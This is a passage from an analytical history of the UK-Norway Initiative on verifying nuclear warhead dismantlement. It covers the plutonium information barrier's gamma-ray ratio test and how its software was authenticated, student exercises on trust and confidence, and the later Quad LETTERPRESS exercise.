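Norway and the United Kingdom noted that a host might regard the exact composition of its plutonium as sensitive. The composition could offer clues to which reactor made the plutonium and how the state ran it, and could help an observer estimate how much plutonium a weapon contains. Plutonium-240 emits most of the neutrons that plutonium gives off spontaneously, so an observer who counted neutrons might work out that a pit held, for example, 240 grams of it. An observer who also knew that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was 0.06 could calculate that the pit contained 4 kilograms of plutonium-239. If the observer knew just that the ratio was below 0.10,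 they could conclude only that the pit contained more than 2.4 kilograms of plutonium-239.

For this reason the partners' barrier tests only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. The Trilateral Initiative used an equivalent test, which required the inverse ratio to be below 0.1. Norway and the United Kingdom did not give their own figure in 2015, so the examples below use the Trilateral one.

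### From gamma rays to a verdict

In 2015 the two governments described the analysis only in outline, but physicists have measured plutonium this way for decades, and the main steps are well known.

The detector first has to collect enough gamma rays, which takes several hours for barriers that test attributes, according to Kütt and Glaser (2019) in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. In the British exercise of December 2010, each group of inspectors had only 75 minutes in the building, so a barrier like this might have to run while they were elsewhere.

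The software then checks for peaks at the energies that identify plutonium-239. If they are there, it compares one peak from plutonium-239 with one from plutonium-240. Plutonium emits most of its gamma rays at low energies, but the casing and container absorb many of these, and other peaks interfere with the plutonium-240 line at about 160 kiloelectronvolts. A common alternative is to compare the plutonium-240 line at about 642 kiloelectronvolts with the plutonium-239 line at about 646. These rays penetrate better. They also have almost the same energy, so the casing absorbs nearly the same share of each, and the host does not have to disclose what the casing is made of.

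Both lines are very faint, however, because fewer than two decays in ten million produce either ray. They are also so close together that a sodium iodide detector would merge them into a single peak, but the germanium detector the partners had already chosen can separate them.

The next step is peak fitting, in which the software models each peak as a bell-shaped curve on a smooth background, adjusts the curves until they match the data, and calculates the area under each one. It may need a third curve for americium-241, which emits gamma rays at almost the same energy as the plutonium-240 line and builds up as plutonium ages.

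The areas do not give the ratio directly, because the two isotopes decay at different rates. *Relative efficiency analysis*, which Sandia National Laboratories' *RelActAuto use instructions* (2025) explain, corrects for this and for the rays that never reach the detector. It produces the amounts of the isotopes relative to one another, which is all that a ratio test needs. For two lines, the calculation is:

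N₂₄₀/N₂₃₉ = (P₂₄₀/P₂₃₉) × (b₂₃₉/b₂₄₀) × (e₂₃₉/e₂₄₀) × (T₂₄₀/T₂₃₉)

N is the number of atoms, P the area of the peak, b the chance that a decay produces that ray, e the share of the rays that the detector records, and T the half-life. For the pair near 640 kiloelectronvolts, the e terms almost cancel. The half-lives are about 6,560 years for plutonium-240 and 24,110 years for plutonium-239, so an atom of plutonium-240 is 3.7 times as likely to decay in a given period. At a ratio of 0.10, the plutonium-240 peak would be roughly a third the size of the plutonium-239 peak.

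Finally, the software compares the ratio with the threshold and turns on a light. It must not show how close the ratio was to the threshold, because that would reveal the number the host wants to protect.

In *Use of artificial neural networks in measuring characteristics of shielded plutonium*, Aitkenhead, Owen and Chambers (2012) tried a very different method, training neural networks on more than 400 gamma spectra to estimate the isotopic ratio and other attributes. Chambers had also written about the Initiative's barrier. Peak fitting seems the better choice for a machine that two governments have to trust, because an inspector can follow each step on paper. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, and few people could tell by reading them whether somebody had altered one.

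### Dounreay and the reference standards

In autumn 2012 the partners tested the barrier on plutonium at a licensed nuclear facility at Dounreay, in the north of Scotland. The samples had a range of isotopic ratios, and each weighed hundreds of grams. Inspectors from Euratom, which checks that civilian nuclear material in Europe stays in civilian use, were present. They were presumably there to watch over the plutonium, so their presence does not imply that Euratom endorsed the barrier.

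After the tests, the engineers modified the barrier to calculate the ratios more accurately. In 2014 they tried the improved analysis on internationally recognised plutonium standards, which also had a range of ratios and whose composition other laboratories had already established. This was a fairer test than reusing the Dounreay samples, because an analysis adjusted to fit one set of samples tends to do well on that set.

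Norway and the United Kingdom used the results to estimate the barrier's rates of false positives and false negatives in a laboratory. A false positive is a green light for plutonium that is not weapons-grade, and a false negative is a red light for plutonium that is. Their 2015 paper does not include these rates or say how inaccurate the barrier was before the changes, so it is hard to judge the instrument from the paper. The tests do establish that the barrier could measure real plutonium, a considerable advance from recognising cobalt.

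The partners had not tested the information barrier on a warhead, where explosives and a casing would surround the plutonium. They also could not tune it for one. According to the two governments, nobody had used proliferative information "either explicitly or tacitly", so British scientists could not hint that one approach would suit a real pit better than another.

### Mistakes near the threshold

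The chance of a mistake depends on how close the true ratio is to the threshold, so a single error rate would not describe the barrier well. The following example does not use the partners' data.

Any measured ratio has some random error, mainly because the detector counts a limited number of gamma rays. If the plutonium-240 peak contains 1,000 counts above a background of 4,000, and the software estimates the background from an equally wide part of the spectrum next to the peak, the standard error of the peak count is the square root of 9,000. That is about 95 counts, or nearly 10 per cent of the peak. If the error in the other peak is small, a ratio of 0.10 would have a standard error of about 0.01.

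With a threshold of 0.10, a standard error of 0.01 and errors that follow the usual bell curve, the barrier would behave like this:

| True ratio | Chance of green | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.08 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.09 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.10 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.11 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.12 | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Plutonium with a true ratio of 0.09 is within the limit, but the barrier would wrongly reject it about 16 per cent of the time. If Torland had presented all ten of its Odin bombs and each had a ratio of 0.09, the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one would have been 82 per cent.

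More precise measurements would reduce false rejections. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in its specification for an earlier American barrier, wanted the ratio measured to 5 per cent. If that means one standard error, the false rejection rate at 0.09 would drop from 16 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. But halving the random error requires four times as many counts, which takes four times as long with the same detector.

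The two sides could instead repeat the measurement and accept the majority result. With three measurements, the rate of wrong rejection at 0.09 would be about 7 per cent. Combining the three spectra before fitting the peaks would lower this to about 4 per cent, but the first prototype could not do so because it deleted its data after every measurement to protect against leaks.

Raising the threshold to 0.12 would nearly eliminate false alarms for material at 0.09, but it would also pass material at 0.11, which is over the original limit, about 84 per cent of the time. Every threshold involves this trade-off, and the two sides would want different thresholds because a false alarm embarrasses an honest host, while a false pass harms the inspectors.

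Inspectors who don't know the true ratio also have to decide how strong a green light is as evidence. If they think a cheating host would use ordinary power-reactor plutonium, with a ratio of perhaps 0.3, a green light is strong evidence against cheating. It is much weaker evidence if the host could get plutonium with a ratio of 0.11, and no evidence if the host has spare weapons-grade plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom described interpreting the result for an unknown item as the remaining challenge.

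### Why the threshold must be fixed

If inspectors could keep changing the threshold, they could work out the exact ratio. A second illustration shows how quickly they could do this.

The inspectors initially know only that the ratio is between 0 and 0.20. The true ratio is 0.06 and, for simplicity, the barrier makes no errors. The inspectors first set the threshold at 0.10 and get a green light, which means the ratio is below 0.10. They then get red at 0.05, green at 0.075 and 0.0625, and red at 0.05625, so the ratio is between 0.05625 and 0.0625. Five tests, each showing only a red or green light, have narrowed the range from a width of 0.20 to about 0.006.

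The threshold therefore has to be part of the treaty or its protocols, and the machine must not let the inspectors alter it.

Even a fixed threshold can reveal information about an item's ratio if the two are close. At the error rates in the table, inspectors who measured an item a hundred times would see about 84 green lights if its ratio were 0.09. If they knew the barrier's standard error, they could then calculate the ratio with an uncertainty of about 0.0015. A host is unlikely to allow a hundred measurements of one warhead, but inspectors might measure many warheads containing plutonium from the same source. An item at 0.06 would reveal far less, because it would almost always pass. A host therefore has reason to want a threshold well away from its warheads' actual ratio and a limit on the number of measurements.

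### One analysis, written twice

The threshold is also a number stored in a computer program. A host that secretly changed it from 0.10 to 0.50 could pass off power-reactor plutonium as weapons-grade, while the rest of the machine worked as the inspectors expected. Checking the software is therefore as important as checking the circuits.

White (2008), in *Tools for Authentication*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, says the examiners must establish that the software does only what it is meant to do, and does so correctly and reliably over many years. White recommends having computer scientists read the program, with automated tools to point out suspicious passages. But many of the commercial tools are proprietary, so the examiners would have to trust software whose own code they cannot inspect.

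The partners wrote two versions of their software to see which would be easier to authenticate. Both carry out the same mathematical analysis, but one is in Ada, a high-level language, and the other is in assembly language, which is low-level.

Ada code is fairly easy to read. An instruction to divide one peak area by another looks much like the formula in the specification. But the processor cannot run Ada directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into binary code. Compilers are large and complicated, and they may rearrange the program considerably. An inspector could read every line of the Ada code, find nothing wrong, and still miss something that a tampered compiler had added to the binary code.

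In assembly language, each line corresponds closely to one processor instruction. The program that translates it, called an assembler, is much simpler than a compiler, and an inspector can compare the binary code with the original almost line by line. But a simple division can take many lines, which makes an error or a hidden instruction easier to overlook than in Ada, where the programmer's intent is clearer.

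Norway and the United Kingdom did not report in 2015 which version had proved easier to check. They concluded more generally that the risks an authentication process must guard against depend on the inspection procedure and may change as the parties develop it. For instance, inspectors have to worry about a secret sequence of button presses that would turn the light green if the host's staff operate the machine, while the host has to worry about a sequence that would reveal the spectrum if the inspectors operate it.

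Engineers can also check the two versions against each other by feeding both the same spectrum. If the lights differ, at least one version contains a mistake or has been tampered with. This check would not reveal a flaw in the mathematics they share, because both would repeat it.

The partners chose a simple computer for the barrier. According to Kütt and Glaser, it used the ATmega2560, an 8-bit microcontroller running at 16 megahertz, with custom software. An earlier American barrier had analysed its data on a computer running a version of Windows XP, which meant examiners had to consider millions of lines of code written by someone else. Even with trustworthy software, hidden circuitry in the chip could compromise a barrier. *Arms Control Verification Research at AWE* (Plant 2016), a talk Plant gave while working there, lists microcontroller analysis among AWE's research topics, along with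 methods for writing highly reliable software and for checking commercial software built into devices.

Norway could work as an equal on equipment authentication because a programmer can look for hidden instructions without knowing anything about warheads. Norway and the United Kingdom recommended authentication as a field that countries with and without nuclear weapons could both explore.

### What others found in the published design

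In April 2015 the two governments promised detailed reports on the barrier by the end of the year, so that others could continue the research. At least one took longer, since *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, 2016) cites a 2016 design document for the Ada software. The partners put the software and circuit diagrams on the project's website, free for anyone to use. This was unusual because developers typically did not publish their designs in detail, according to the abstract of *Information barrier experimental*, a 2018 journal article about another prototype.

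Publishing the design lets a country outside the project check it for itself, which the Trilateral Initiative's confidential annexes did not allow. It also gives a potential cheat the exact rules that a fake has to satisfy. The partners were probably still right to publish, because any inspecting country would need to know the design, and a host would know it anyway.

The most detailed criticism came from Norway. *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) analysed the published algorithm using the project's own spectra from plutonium samples. The preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how the algorithm fitted peaks. Reistad and colleagues also thought its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and they examined whether other radioactive sources could spoil the result.

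The plutonium-240 peak is faint, so a host with power-reactor plutonium could hide it in background counts by placing another radiation source nearby. If the software treated a peak it could not find as zero, it would calculate a very low ratio and show a green light. A careful design would give no result unless the measurement was precise enough. In the December 2010 exercise, Torland had left the question of background to the engineers, who on this evidence had not fully resolved it.

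In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) then tried the algorithm on data from used reactor fuel, a hard test because the fuel contains many other radioactive substances. The results agreed well with those from PC-FRAM, an established program for analysing plutonium, although the other substances and the choice of energy region caused some discrepancies. The agreement supports the basic mathematics, but it is weaker evidence that the barrier could resist a deliberate fake, since nobody had designed the fuel to deceive it.

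Both studies found fault with the project's work, although most of their authors worked for the Institute for Energy Technology or the Norwegian radiation authority, which had been partners in the Initiative.

Yan and Glaser (2015) reviewed the field more broadly in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*. A conference version, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, compared seven systems that test attributes, from the United States, Russia, China and the Initiative. The Initiative's was the only one that did not test the mass of the plutonium. Yan and Glaser also wrote that the Initiative had so far used only cobalt-60 and sodium-22 as substitutes for plutonium, although the Dounreay tests had already taken place. The Initiative had not yet published its detailed reports, and even specialists apparently found it hard to keep up with the project without them.

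There was reportedly broad agreement that templates are harder to cheat than attributes, because a fake would have to match a known warhead's whole radiation pattern. But the template is itself secret, and someone has to store it securely between inspections. Attributes suited the Initiative better because its engineers could test the barrier on unclassified plutonium standards, without needing a reading from a British warhead.

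### A research tool and its successors

Norway and the United Kingdom stressed in 2015 that the barrier was a "research tool" for learning how two parties can build and maintain confidence in equipment. They said that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection and left the details to later reports. The description was accurate, since the barrier worked in a laboratory but did not measure mass and could not show that an object was a warhead. In his 2016 talk, Reistad added that researchers had explored only a limited number of approaches, and he called the whole area scientifically unexplored despite the Initiative's work.

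Kütt and Glaser argued in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced a successful information barrier, meaning one that a host would allow near classified items and that also gave inspectors high confidence. Such confidence might require inspectors to examine the equipment after a measurement. This criticism applies to the Initiative's barrier too, since inspectors could not examine its data-processing module afterwards.

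Kütt, Glaser and Göttsche tried to simplify the problem by building cheaper, simpler machines. The first, the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX), used a small commercial computer board to compare an object with a template, and its parts cost about $700. In one trial they made a template from a cobalt-60 source, then took 50 one-minute measurements of the same source alone and 50 with a weak caesium-137 source beside it, which added about 7 per cent to the count. They scored each measurement's difference from the template on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores averaged 0.004 for the cobalt alone and 0.016 with the caesium added, each with a spread of 0.003. A cut-off of 0.010 separated the two sets reliably, but it is only two spreads from either average, so a longer series would probably include a few mistakes. They published the software but could not publish the full design of the commercial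 board, which they regarded as a temporary solution.

For the second machine, IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has about 4,200 transistors, all of which enthusiasts have mapped, while a modern processor has billions. It is also implausible that anyone in the 1970s hid a switch in the chip to defeat an inspection that nobody had yet planned. A government could still put a modern chip in an old case, so inspectors would need to check that the processor was old, but they could compare it with the complete map.

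| | Initiative's plutonium barrier | IBX | IBX II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Attributes | Template | Template |
| Processor | 8-bit, 16 MHz | 32-bit, 866 MHz | 8-bit, 1 MHz |
| Operating system | None, custom software | Linux | Apple IIe's built-in software |
| Stores a secret template | No | Yes | Yes |

IBX II takes two to three minutes per measurement, but it could not replace the Initiative's barrier. It sorts gamma rays into 256 channels, each about 12 kiloelectronvolts wide, so both plutonium lines near 640 kiloelectronvolts would usually fall into the same channel. It is simple partly because it does not measure the ratio.

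The secret template remains a problem for both machines. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) note that an American system identifies objects from only 16 numbers, and propose a form of template matching that would not reveal classified information.

Researchers at Sandia have looked for ways to divide control of the machine. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposed supplying the electronics and the software that runs on them separately. This could make cheating harder, since whoever tampered with one part would have to anticipate the other. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) proposed protecting the data with software instead of custom hardware. That would avoid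 designing a new machine for each treaty, but it makes checking the program even more important.

The most recent work on that check is differential fuzz testing of radiation detectors, the subject of papers from December 2025 and January 2026 listed in Berkeley Lab's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering*. Examiners feed many unusual inputs to two systems that should behave identically, then look for differences in how they respond. The Initiative's Ada and assembly versions would suit this test. It could catch careless tampering without anyone reading the code, but it would probably miss a switch that responds only to one long secret sequence, because random inputs are very unlikely to include that sequence.

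## 2011–2015: research on trust and confidence

The inspectors reported high confidence in Norway in 2009 and low confidence in Britain in 2010, but nobody had agreed what those phrases meant. Two inspectors might both report "high confidence" when one put the odds that the pit had reached the store at ten to one and the other at a hundred to one. After the exercises, Norway and the United Kingdom wanted to know what high confidence means when the host controls what inspectors see, how inspectors gain or lose it, how anyone could measure it, and how much is enough. The partners put some of these questions to other governments in 2011, then studied them in exercises with students.

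### The London workshop

From 7 to 9 December 2011 the partners held a workshop in London for countries that had shown interest in the Initiative. Twelve non-nuclear-weapon states sent delegates, and the United States attended as an expert on verification research. The organisers had asked for negotiators, inspectors and managers who had dealt with foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Several countries presented their own technical work.

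The UK-Norway Initiative reported that inspectors could not be completely confident while the host had secrets to protect. The delegates discussed how much confidence would be enough, but the report doesn't give a figure. No single figure would suit every treaty, because the harm from one hidden warhead depends on how many other weapons remain. One extra warhead changes little if two countries keep 1,000 each, but it could be decisive if every country has promised to keep none.

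The delegates also discussed building up confidence from many separate pieces of evidence, much as British researchers had suggested in 2005. They thought sufficient confidence was more likely if a treaty covered more of a weapon's life than just its dismantlement. They also noted that inspectors would probably find a host's declarations more believable if the host was open about its whole stockpile. A host that lied about one warhead would then have to keep the lie consistent with its records of deployment, transport and storage. But the host may want to keep those records secret too.

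Several delegations thought other countries would find the results credible only if states without nuclear weapons were involved. The delegates recognised that involving these states would bring risks as well as benefits, though the Initiative's report does not list the risks. The obvious risk is a leak of design information. Another is that an inexperienced country might miss a violation and make a false result more credible, which would be worse than having no inspectors from that country.

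The delegates' support is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisers had invited countries that were already interested, and one of the organisers' stated aims was to show that cooperation from states without nuclear weapons was necessary. The delegates did not settle whether outsiders such as non-governmental organisations should also take part in inspections.

A purpose-built dismantlement plant would have kept inspectors out of buildings that were not designed for inspections, where their visits could interrupt routine work. But it would have been expensive, and the delegates saw that it would leave many technical problems unsolved and that the host would still have to protect warhead designs. The delegates also warned that people from different cultures might reach different results, and the partners could begin to investigate this by bringing in new players.

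### From teaching exercise to experiment

The University of Oslo says it ran a simplified version of the Initiative's scenario with King's College London in June 2011, with students playing inspectors at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology. Oslo planned another simulation with King's for June 2012 and a later one with the University of Hamburg, both with Norwegian government funding. These simulations were mainly for teaching.

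In 2013 the Initiative and King's began a new series of exercises, designed for research as well as teaching. They had completed six by April 2015, with students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Reistad counted eight by November 2016. Plant says that the King's project used facilities associated with JEEP II, a research reactor at Kjeller, and traces the project's themes to the frustrating British exercise of 2010.

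The new exercises were much narrower than the inspection of 2009. *Seminar on disarmament in Oslo* (Sahling, 2014) describes the one that students from Hamburg took part in that summer. In the scenario, an emergency had interrupted the camera surveillance of a building where the host stored nuclear weapon components. The students had to verify that all the components were in place and that nobody had done anything illegal during the interruption. British and Norwegian experts played the building's operators. The students carried out physical checks, negotiated for access and tried to work out from these conversations what had happened. To prepare, they heard from a Scotland Yard detective and a former member of UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War.

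The problem was well chosen because inspectors can answer the two questions with very different degrees of certainty. They can count the containers and check the seals to find out whether the components are in place now. But no later measurement can replace the missing footage, and someone might have opened a container, copied or altered a part, and closed it again. If the seals don't settle the matter, the inspectors have to decide whether to believe the operators' account.

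To keep misunderstandings about the rules from affecting the results, the organisers began every exercise with lectures and a mission briefing. They defined the treaty's aims, the inspection procedures, the managed access rules and each side's rights in advance, whereas in 2010 the two teams had not agreed on what "facility" meant.

The researchers controlled technical information, which they expected to affect confidence, and human factors, which they expected to affect trust, and observed how both affected the inspectors' assessment. Norway and the United Kingdom did not specify in 2015 which of these changed from one exercise to the next. Such an experiment could, for example, give two teams the same seals and documents but have the host explain everything willingly to one team and answer the other curtly. If the first team reported more confidence, the host's manner would be the likely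 reason.

The researchers collected data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and feedback from students during play. Feedback during play is particularly useful because it can show when a judgement changed. A student who learns at the end that the host was honest may remember having been less suspicious than they were. But repeatedly asking students how much they trust the host may make them think about trust more than they otherwise would. In focus groups, one confident speaker can change what everyone else reports.

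### What the King's team found

Bowen and Elbahtimy, with their colleagues Christopher Hobbs and Matthew Moran, published the results in 2018 in *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. They argue that because inspectors can never verify everything, perceptions of the host's intentions can influence the outcome, so verification is not purely a dispassionate scientific process.

In *Brunts on Bowen and ElBahtimy and Hobbs and Moran*, a review for the academic network H-Net, Brunts (2020) explains that inspectors gain confidence from the steps they can observe and have to rely on trust for those they cannot. The exercises were built around such a gap in observation, a break in the chain of custody at a single site. The two sides had to discuss its causes and negotiate whether the inspectors could accept it.

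The team concluded that trust and other human factors play a "subtle but powerful role", and that it would be "reductive, and even dangerous" to treat verification as solely technical. According to Brunts, the effect on the participants' perceptions appeared clear in the discussions after the simulation. These results support the Norwegian reviewers' complaint in 2007 that the British research neglected people.

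The results do not establish how large the effect is. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) draws on six simulations and describes the data as qualitative. Norway and the United Kingdom did not say how many students took part, but the number of teams matters more, because members of a team talk to each other and do not reach their judgements independently.

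Six teams could prove little statistically. Suppose each exercise had one team of inspectors, and the organisers gave three teams a friendly host and three an unfriendly one. The clearest possible result would be for all three teams with the friendly host to report more confidence than any of the others. If the host's manner had no effect, this would still happen one time in 20, because there are 20 equally likely sets of three teams that could report the most confidence. That only just meets the usual 5 per cent standard in social science, and the result would miss it if even one team with an unfriendly host reported more confidence than a team with a friendly one. With eight teams, split evenly, the chance would fall to one in 70.

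The scenario also made trust likely to matter, because the organisers removed the camera footage and asked students to talk to the operators, so the students had to judge whether the operators were honest. The exercises are good evidence that trust affects judgement when there isn't enough physical evidence. They can't show how often that would happen in a real inspection, which depends on the treaty and the equipment.

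A study of perceptions does not test whether the inspectors were right. Brunts records that the team itself said the subject needed more research, especially where the two sides are adversaries or one might deceive the other. Planting fakes, as Field Test 34 did, could have shown whether trust made the students' judgements less accurate. A team that says it is 90 per cent sure in each of ten cases should be wrong about once, and if it is wrong four times, it is overconfident.

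The King's team was also close to the project it was studying. *Trust and the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Elbahtimy, Bowen and Moran, 2017) describes two years of research that the team conducted with help from the Initiative's own laboratories. The co-authors of the 2016 paper included Allen, who worked for AWE, and Reistad, of the Institute for Energy Technology. Elbahtimy had observed the Initiative for VERTIC in 2008 and 2009, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *King's College London* profile. These ties gave the team access and experience that outsiders would have lacked. However, nobody independent of the Initiative has confirmed the findings by repeating the exercises.

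### Trust without confidence, and confidence without trust

The King's team defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a positive expectation of another party's motives and intentions. Norway and the United Kingdom pointed out that a state can have either without the other.

Britain's reductions show trust without confidence. Plant notes that Britain has cut its warhead stockpile considerably, but without verification. Norway, as an ally, may well believe that Britain has done what it announced, but it would have had no reliable way to find out if Britain had secretly kept some of the warheads.

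The Cold War is an example of confidence without trust. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missile launchers, and each used satellites to check on the other. Neither expected the other to be honest for its own sake, but missile silos took a long time to dig and were visible from space. Warheads are much harder to monitor this way because they can fit in a container and be hidden under a roof.

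Norway and the United Kingdom want warhead verification to resemble the second case. They wrote in 2015 that a regime must be able to produce high confidence "regardless of the level of trust between the parties". This requirement and the King's team's conclusion that trust affects inspectors' judgements may seem to conflict, but both could be right, because the governments were setting a standard for a regime and the researchers were describing how people behave.

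### High confidence at any level of trust

Whether a regime can meet the governments' standard depends on which kind of confidence they mean. Inspectors may be confident in their ability to detect cheating, or confident that the host has not cheated. The second kind also depends on how likely the host was to cheat in the first place. Similarly, a silent smoke alarm is less reassuring in a fireworks factory than in a stone cellar, even if it is equally reliable in both, because a fire was more likely in the factory.

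For inspectors, the calculation follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

odds of honesty after a pass = odds of honesty before × (chance an honest host passes / chance a cheating host passes)

Suppose an honest host passes an inspection 95 per cent of the time and a cheating host passes 10 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the host is honest by 9.5. These numbers do not come from the exercises.

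| Belief in the host's honesty before inspection | Belief after a pass | Cheats could pass at most this often for belief to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 45% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 51.4% | 0.6% |

The first column roughly represents trust. All three groups of inspectors used the same methods and would catch nine cheats in ten, so they could be equally confident of detecting cheating. But the most suspicious group would still put the chance that the host was honest at little better than even. For that group to be 95 per cent sure of the host's honesty, the inspection could miss only about one cheat in 180, while an inspection for the most trusting group could miss almost half.

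The governments' standard is therefore reasonable when applied to the ability to detect cheating. It is much harder to meet when applied to confidence that the host complied, and impossible to meet if the inspectors are certain from the start that the host is lying. A regime that satisfies Norway might be far too weak to satisfy a government that regards Britain as an enemy.

Combining several checks could provide much of the evidence that inspectors lack. The most suspicious inspectors need a pass to multiply the odds that the host is honest by 171. Three independent checks could achieve this if an honest host was six times as likely as a cheating one to pass each of them, since 6 × 6 × 6 is 216. But their independence is doubtful if the host supplies all the equipment.

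Trust also affects the calculation because inspectors who suspect the host will doubt the figure of 10 per cent, which assumes that the equipment works as described. Authentication, or proof that the equipment's data are genuine, is therefore important. Norway and the United Kingdom regarded it as central to "true confidence" in the technical side of verification.

### When familiarity passes for evidence

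The two governments also warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in those hosts for confidence in the process. The friendlier relations between the teams in Norway had already created that risk.

After reviewing all the exercises, Norway and the United Kingdom listed three things that had raised inspectors' confidence: isolating the weapon and keeping it in a chain of custody, knowing how the plant worked, and having a host that tried to help. Ambiguous or inconsistent information had lowered it. These factors influenced the inspectors, but they may differ from the factors that should have.

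Evidence that a host is complying is weak if a cheating host would be likely to produce it too. An intact seal is therefore fairly good evidence, provided it is hard to copy, but helpfulness is poor evidence. Secrecy is not strong evidence of cheating either. McNeill, Borgo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification as a Systems Problem* that even a state committed to complying will probably want to disclose as little as possible. Inconsistent answers are also ambiguous, since honest staff misremember things and a dishonest host may have rehearsed.

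Norway and the United Kingdom argue that knowledge of the plant can help because inspectors who know the normal routine will notice a departure from it. Their example is emergency procedures, which inspectors might find reassuring to understand even if the treaty does not cover them. In the blackout scenario, inspectors who knew the procedures could have asked whether the staff had followed them and whether the cameras should have failed.

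But the host largely determines what inspectors come to see as normal. If a lorry leaves the plant every Thursday from the first week of monitoring, the inspectors may stop noticing it, and the host could later use it to remove a pit. The governments' method is to show that the host's declaration is "the only plausible explanation" for the evidence. That requires inspectors to keep thinking of other explanations, and they are likely to think of fewer once they like the people they are inspecting.

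An inspecting government could move its inspectors between sites to stop them getting too close to their hosts, but they would then lose the knowledge that lets them spot something unusual. It might do better to keep the same inspectors and send their photographs, measurements and notes to a second team that never meets the host. If the first team is much more confident than the second, its members should have to explain why. They may have noticed something that the records don't show, or they may simply have come to trust the host.

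### Students and inspectors from rival states

Student exercises are cheap enough to repeat, unlike the large exercises of 2008 to 2010. Organisers can give several teams the same problem, and the students don't need access to a weapons plant. The exercises are well suited to finding confusing instructions, testing questionnaires and generating ideas for larger studies.

The exercises are less suited to predicting what a Russian inspector would conclude at an American plant. Students who choose a course on disarmament are probably more sympathetic to it than most officials. The students were also inexperienced, and in the 2014 exercise they may have deferred to the subject experts they were negotiating with. If they wrongly accepted the host's account, they would not lose their jobs or leave their country facing a hidden weapon.

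The series also could do little to settle whether culture affects results. The students came from six countries, but nationality is hard to separate from training, fluency in English and the personalities in each team. For this purpose, two students from different countries may have more in common than a Russian student and a Russian military inspector.

Confidence also appeared fragile in a more realistic exercise, a mock dismantlement that Britain and the United States ran in 2010 and 2011 using real fissile material at Burghfield. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the exercise showed that the shared confidence on which verification depends "could be easily disrupted". But the two governments are close allies, so this exercise did not test inspectors from a rival state either.

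Brunts expects human factors to have a much greater influence between adversaries, where deception is possible and worthwhile. He may be right, since suspicious inspectors could read every delay as a trick. But rival governments also have reasons to limit the influence of any one inspector's feelings, and they can do so by training inspectors to expect deception, comparing their reports with intelligence from other sources and having officials at home make the final judgement. Those officials would also distrust the host, whom they would not have met.

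## 2015–2026: later exercises and assessments of the Initiative

After 2015 Britain and Norway moved their joint work into a larger group with Sweden and the United States, the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Britain had hosted the group's first exploratory meeting later in 2015, after the NPT Review Conference that May failed to reach agreement. The partnership has two nuclear-weapon states and two non-nuclear-weapon states. According to Plant, the United States had not previously worked with non-nuclear-weapon states on verification research.

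The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a much larger forum that the United States also launched in 2015, took some of its early material from the Initiative. CBRNE Central, a trade news site, reports that experts from 25 countries met in Oslo that November and visited the Institute for Energy Technology to see the Initiative's equipment and procedures. The Partnership's members later used the British–Norwegian information barrier to prompt technical discussion, but Plant says the barrier did not become central to later research.

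### LETTERPRESS

The four countries spent two years preparing their first exercise, LETTERPRESS. It ran for two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in the east of England where much of the warhead infrastructure still stood. The planners used realistic handling procedures, and casings and containers from the WE177, the bomb Britain had retired in 1998. Unlike the Initiative's exercise sites, Honington had been built for real bombs. But it no longer had an arsenal to keep ready, so the exercise could not show how much inspectors would disrupt a working base.

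The LETTERPRESS scenario also began earlier in the process than the Initiative's, which had always started with the bomb at the dismantlement plant. The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) explains that LETTERPRESS covered the period between a warhead's removal from deployment and its delivery for dismantlement. A 1997 American study had suggested starting this early to ease the initialization problem.

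The players also simulated checks on warheads that were staying in service and compared these warheads with retired ones. A host needs its active warheads to work, so if the retired ones give the same readings, they are probably real too. But the host would have to let inspectors measure weapons it still relies on, which is a bigger concession than opening a dismantlement plant.

Another task was to confirm that the host's declaration for the site was complete. This means looking for undeclared items, so inspectors need access to places where the host says there is nothing to declare.

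*Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the multilateral inspection body succeeded within the game and that both nuclear-armed and non-nuclear-armed states contributed. A mixed team has the advantage that some of its members know how nuclear bases work. It also has a problem that the two-country exercises did not. If an American inspector notices something that reveals a feature of the warhead's design, Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevents the inspector from explaining it to a Swedish colleague, who then has to accept the American's conclusion on trust.

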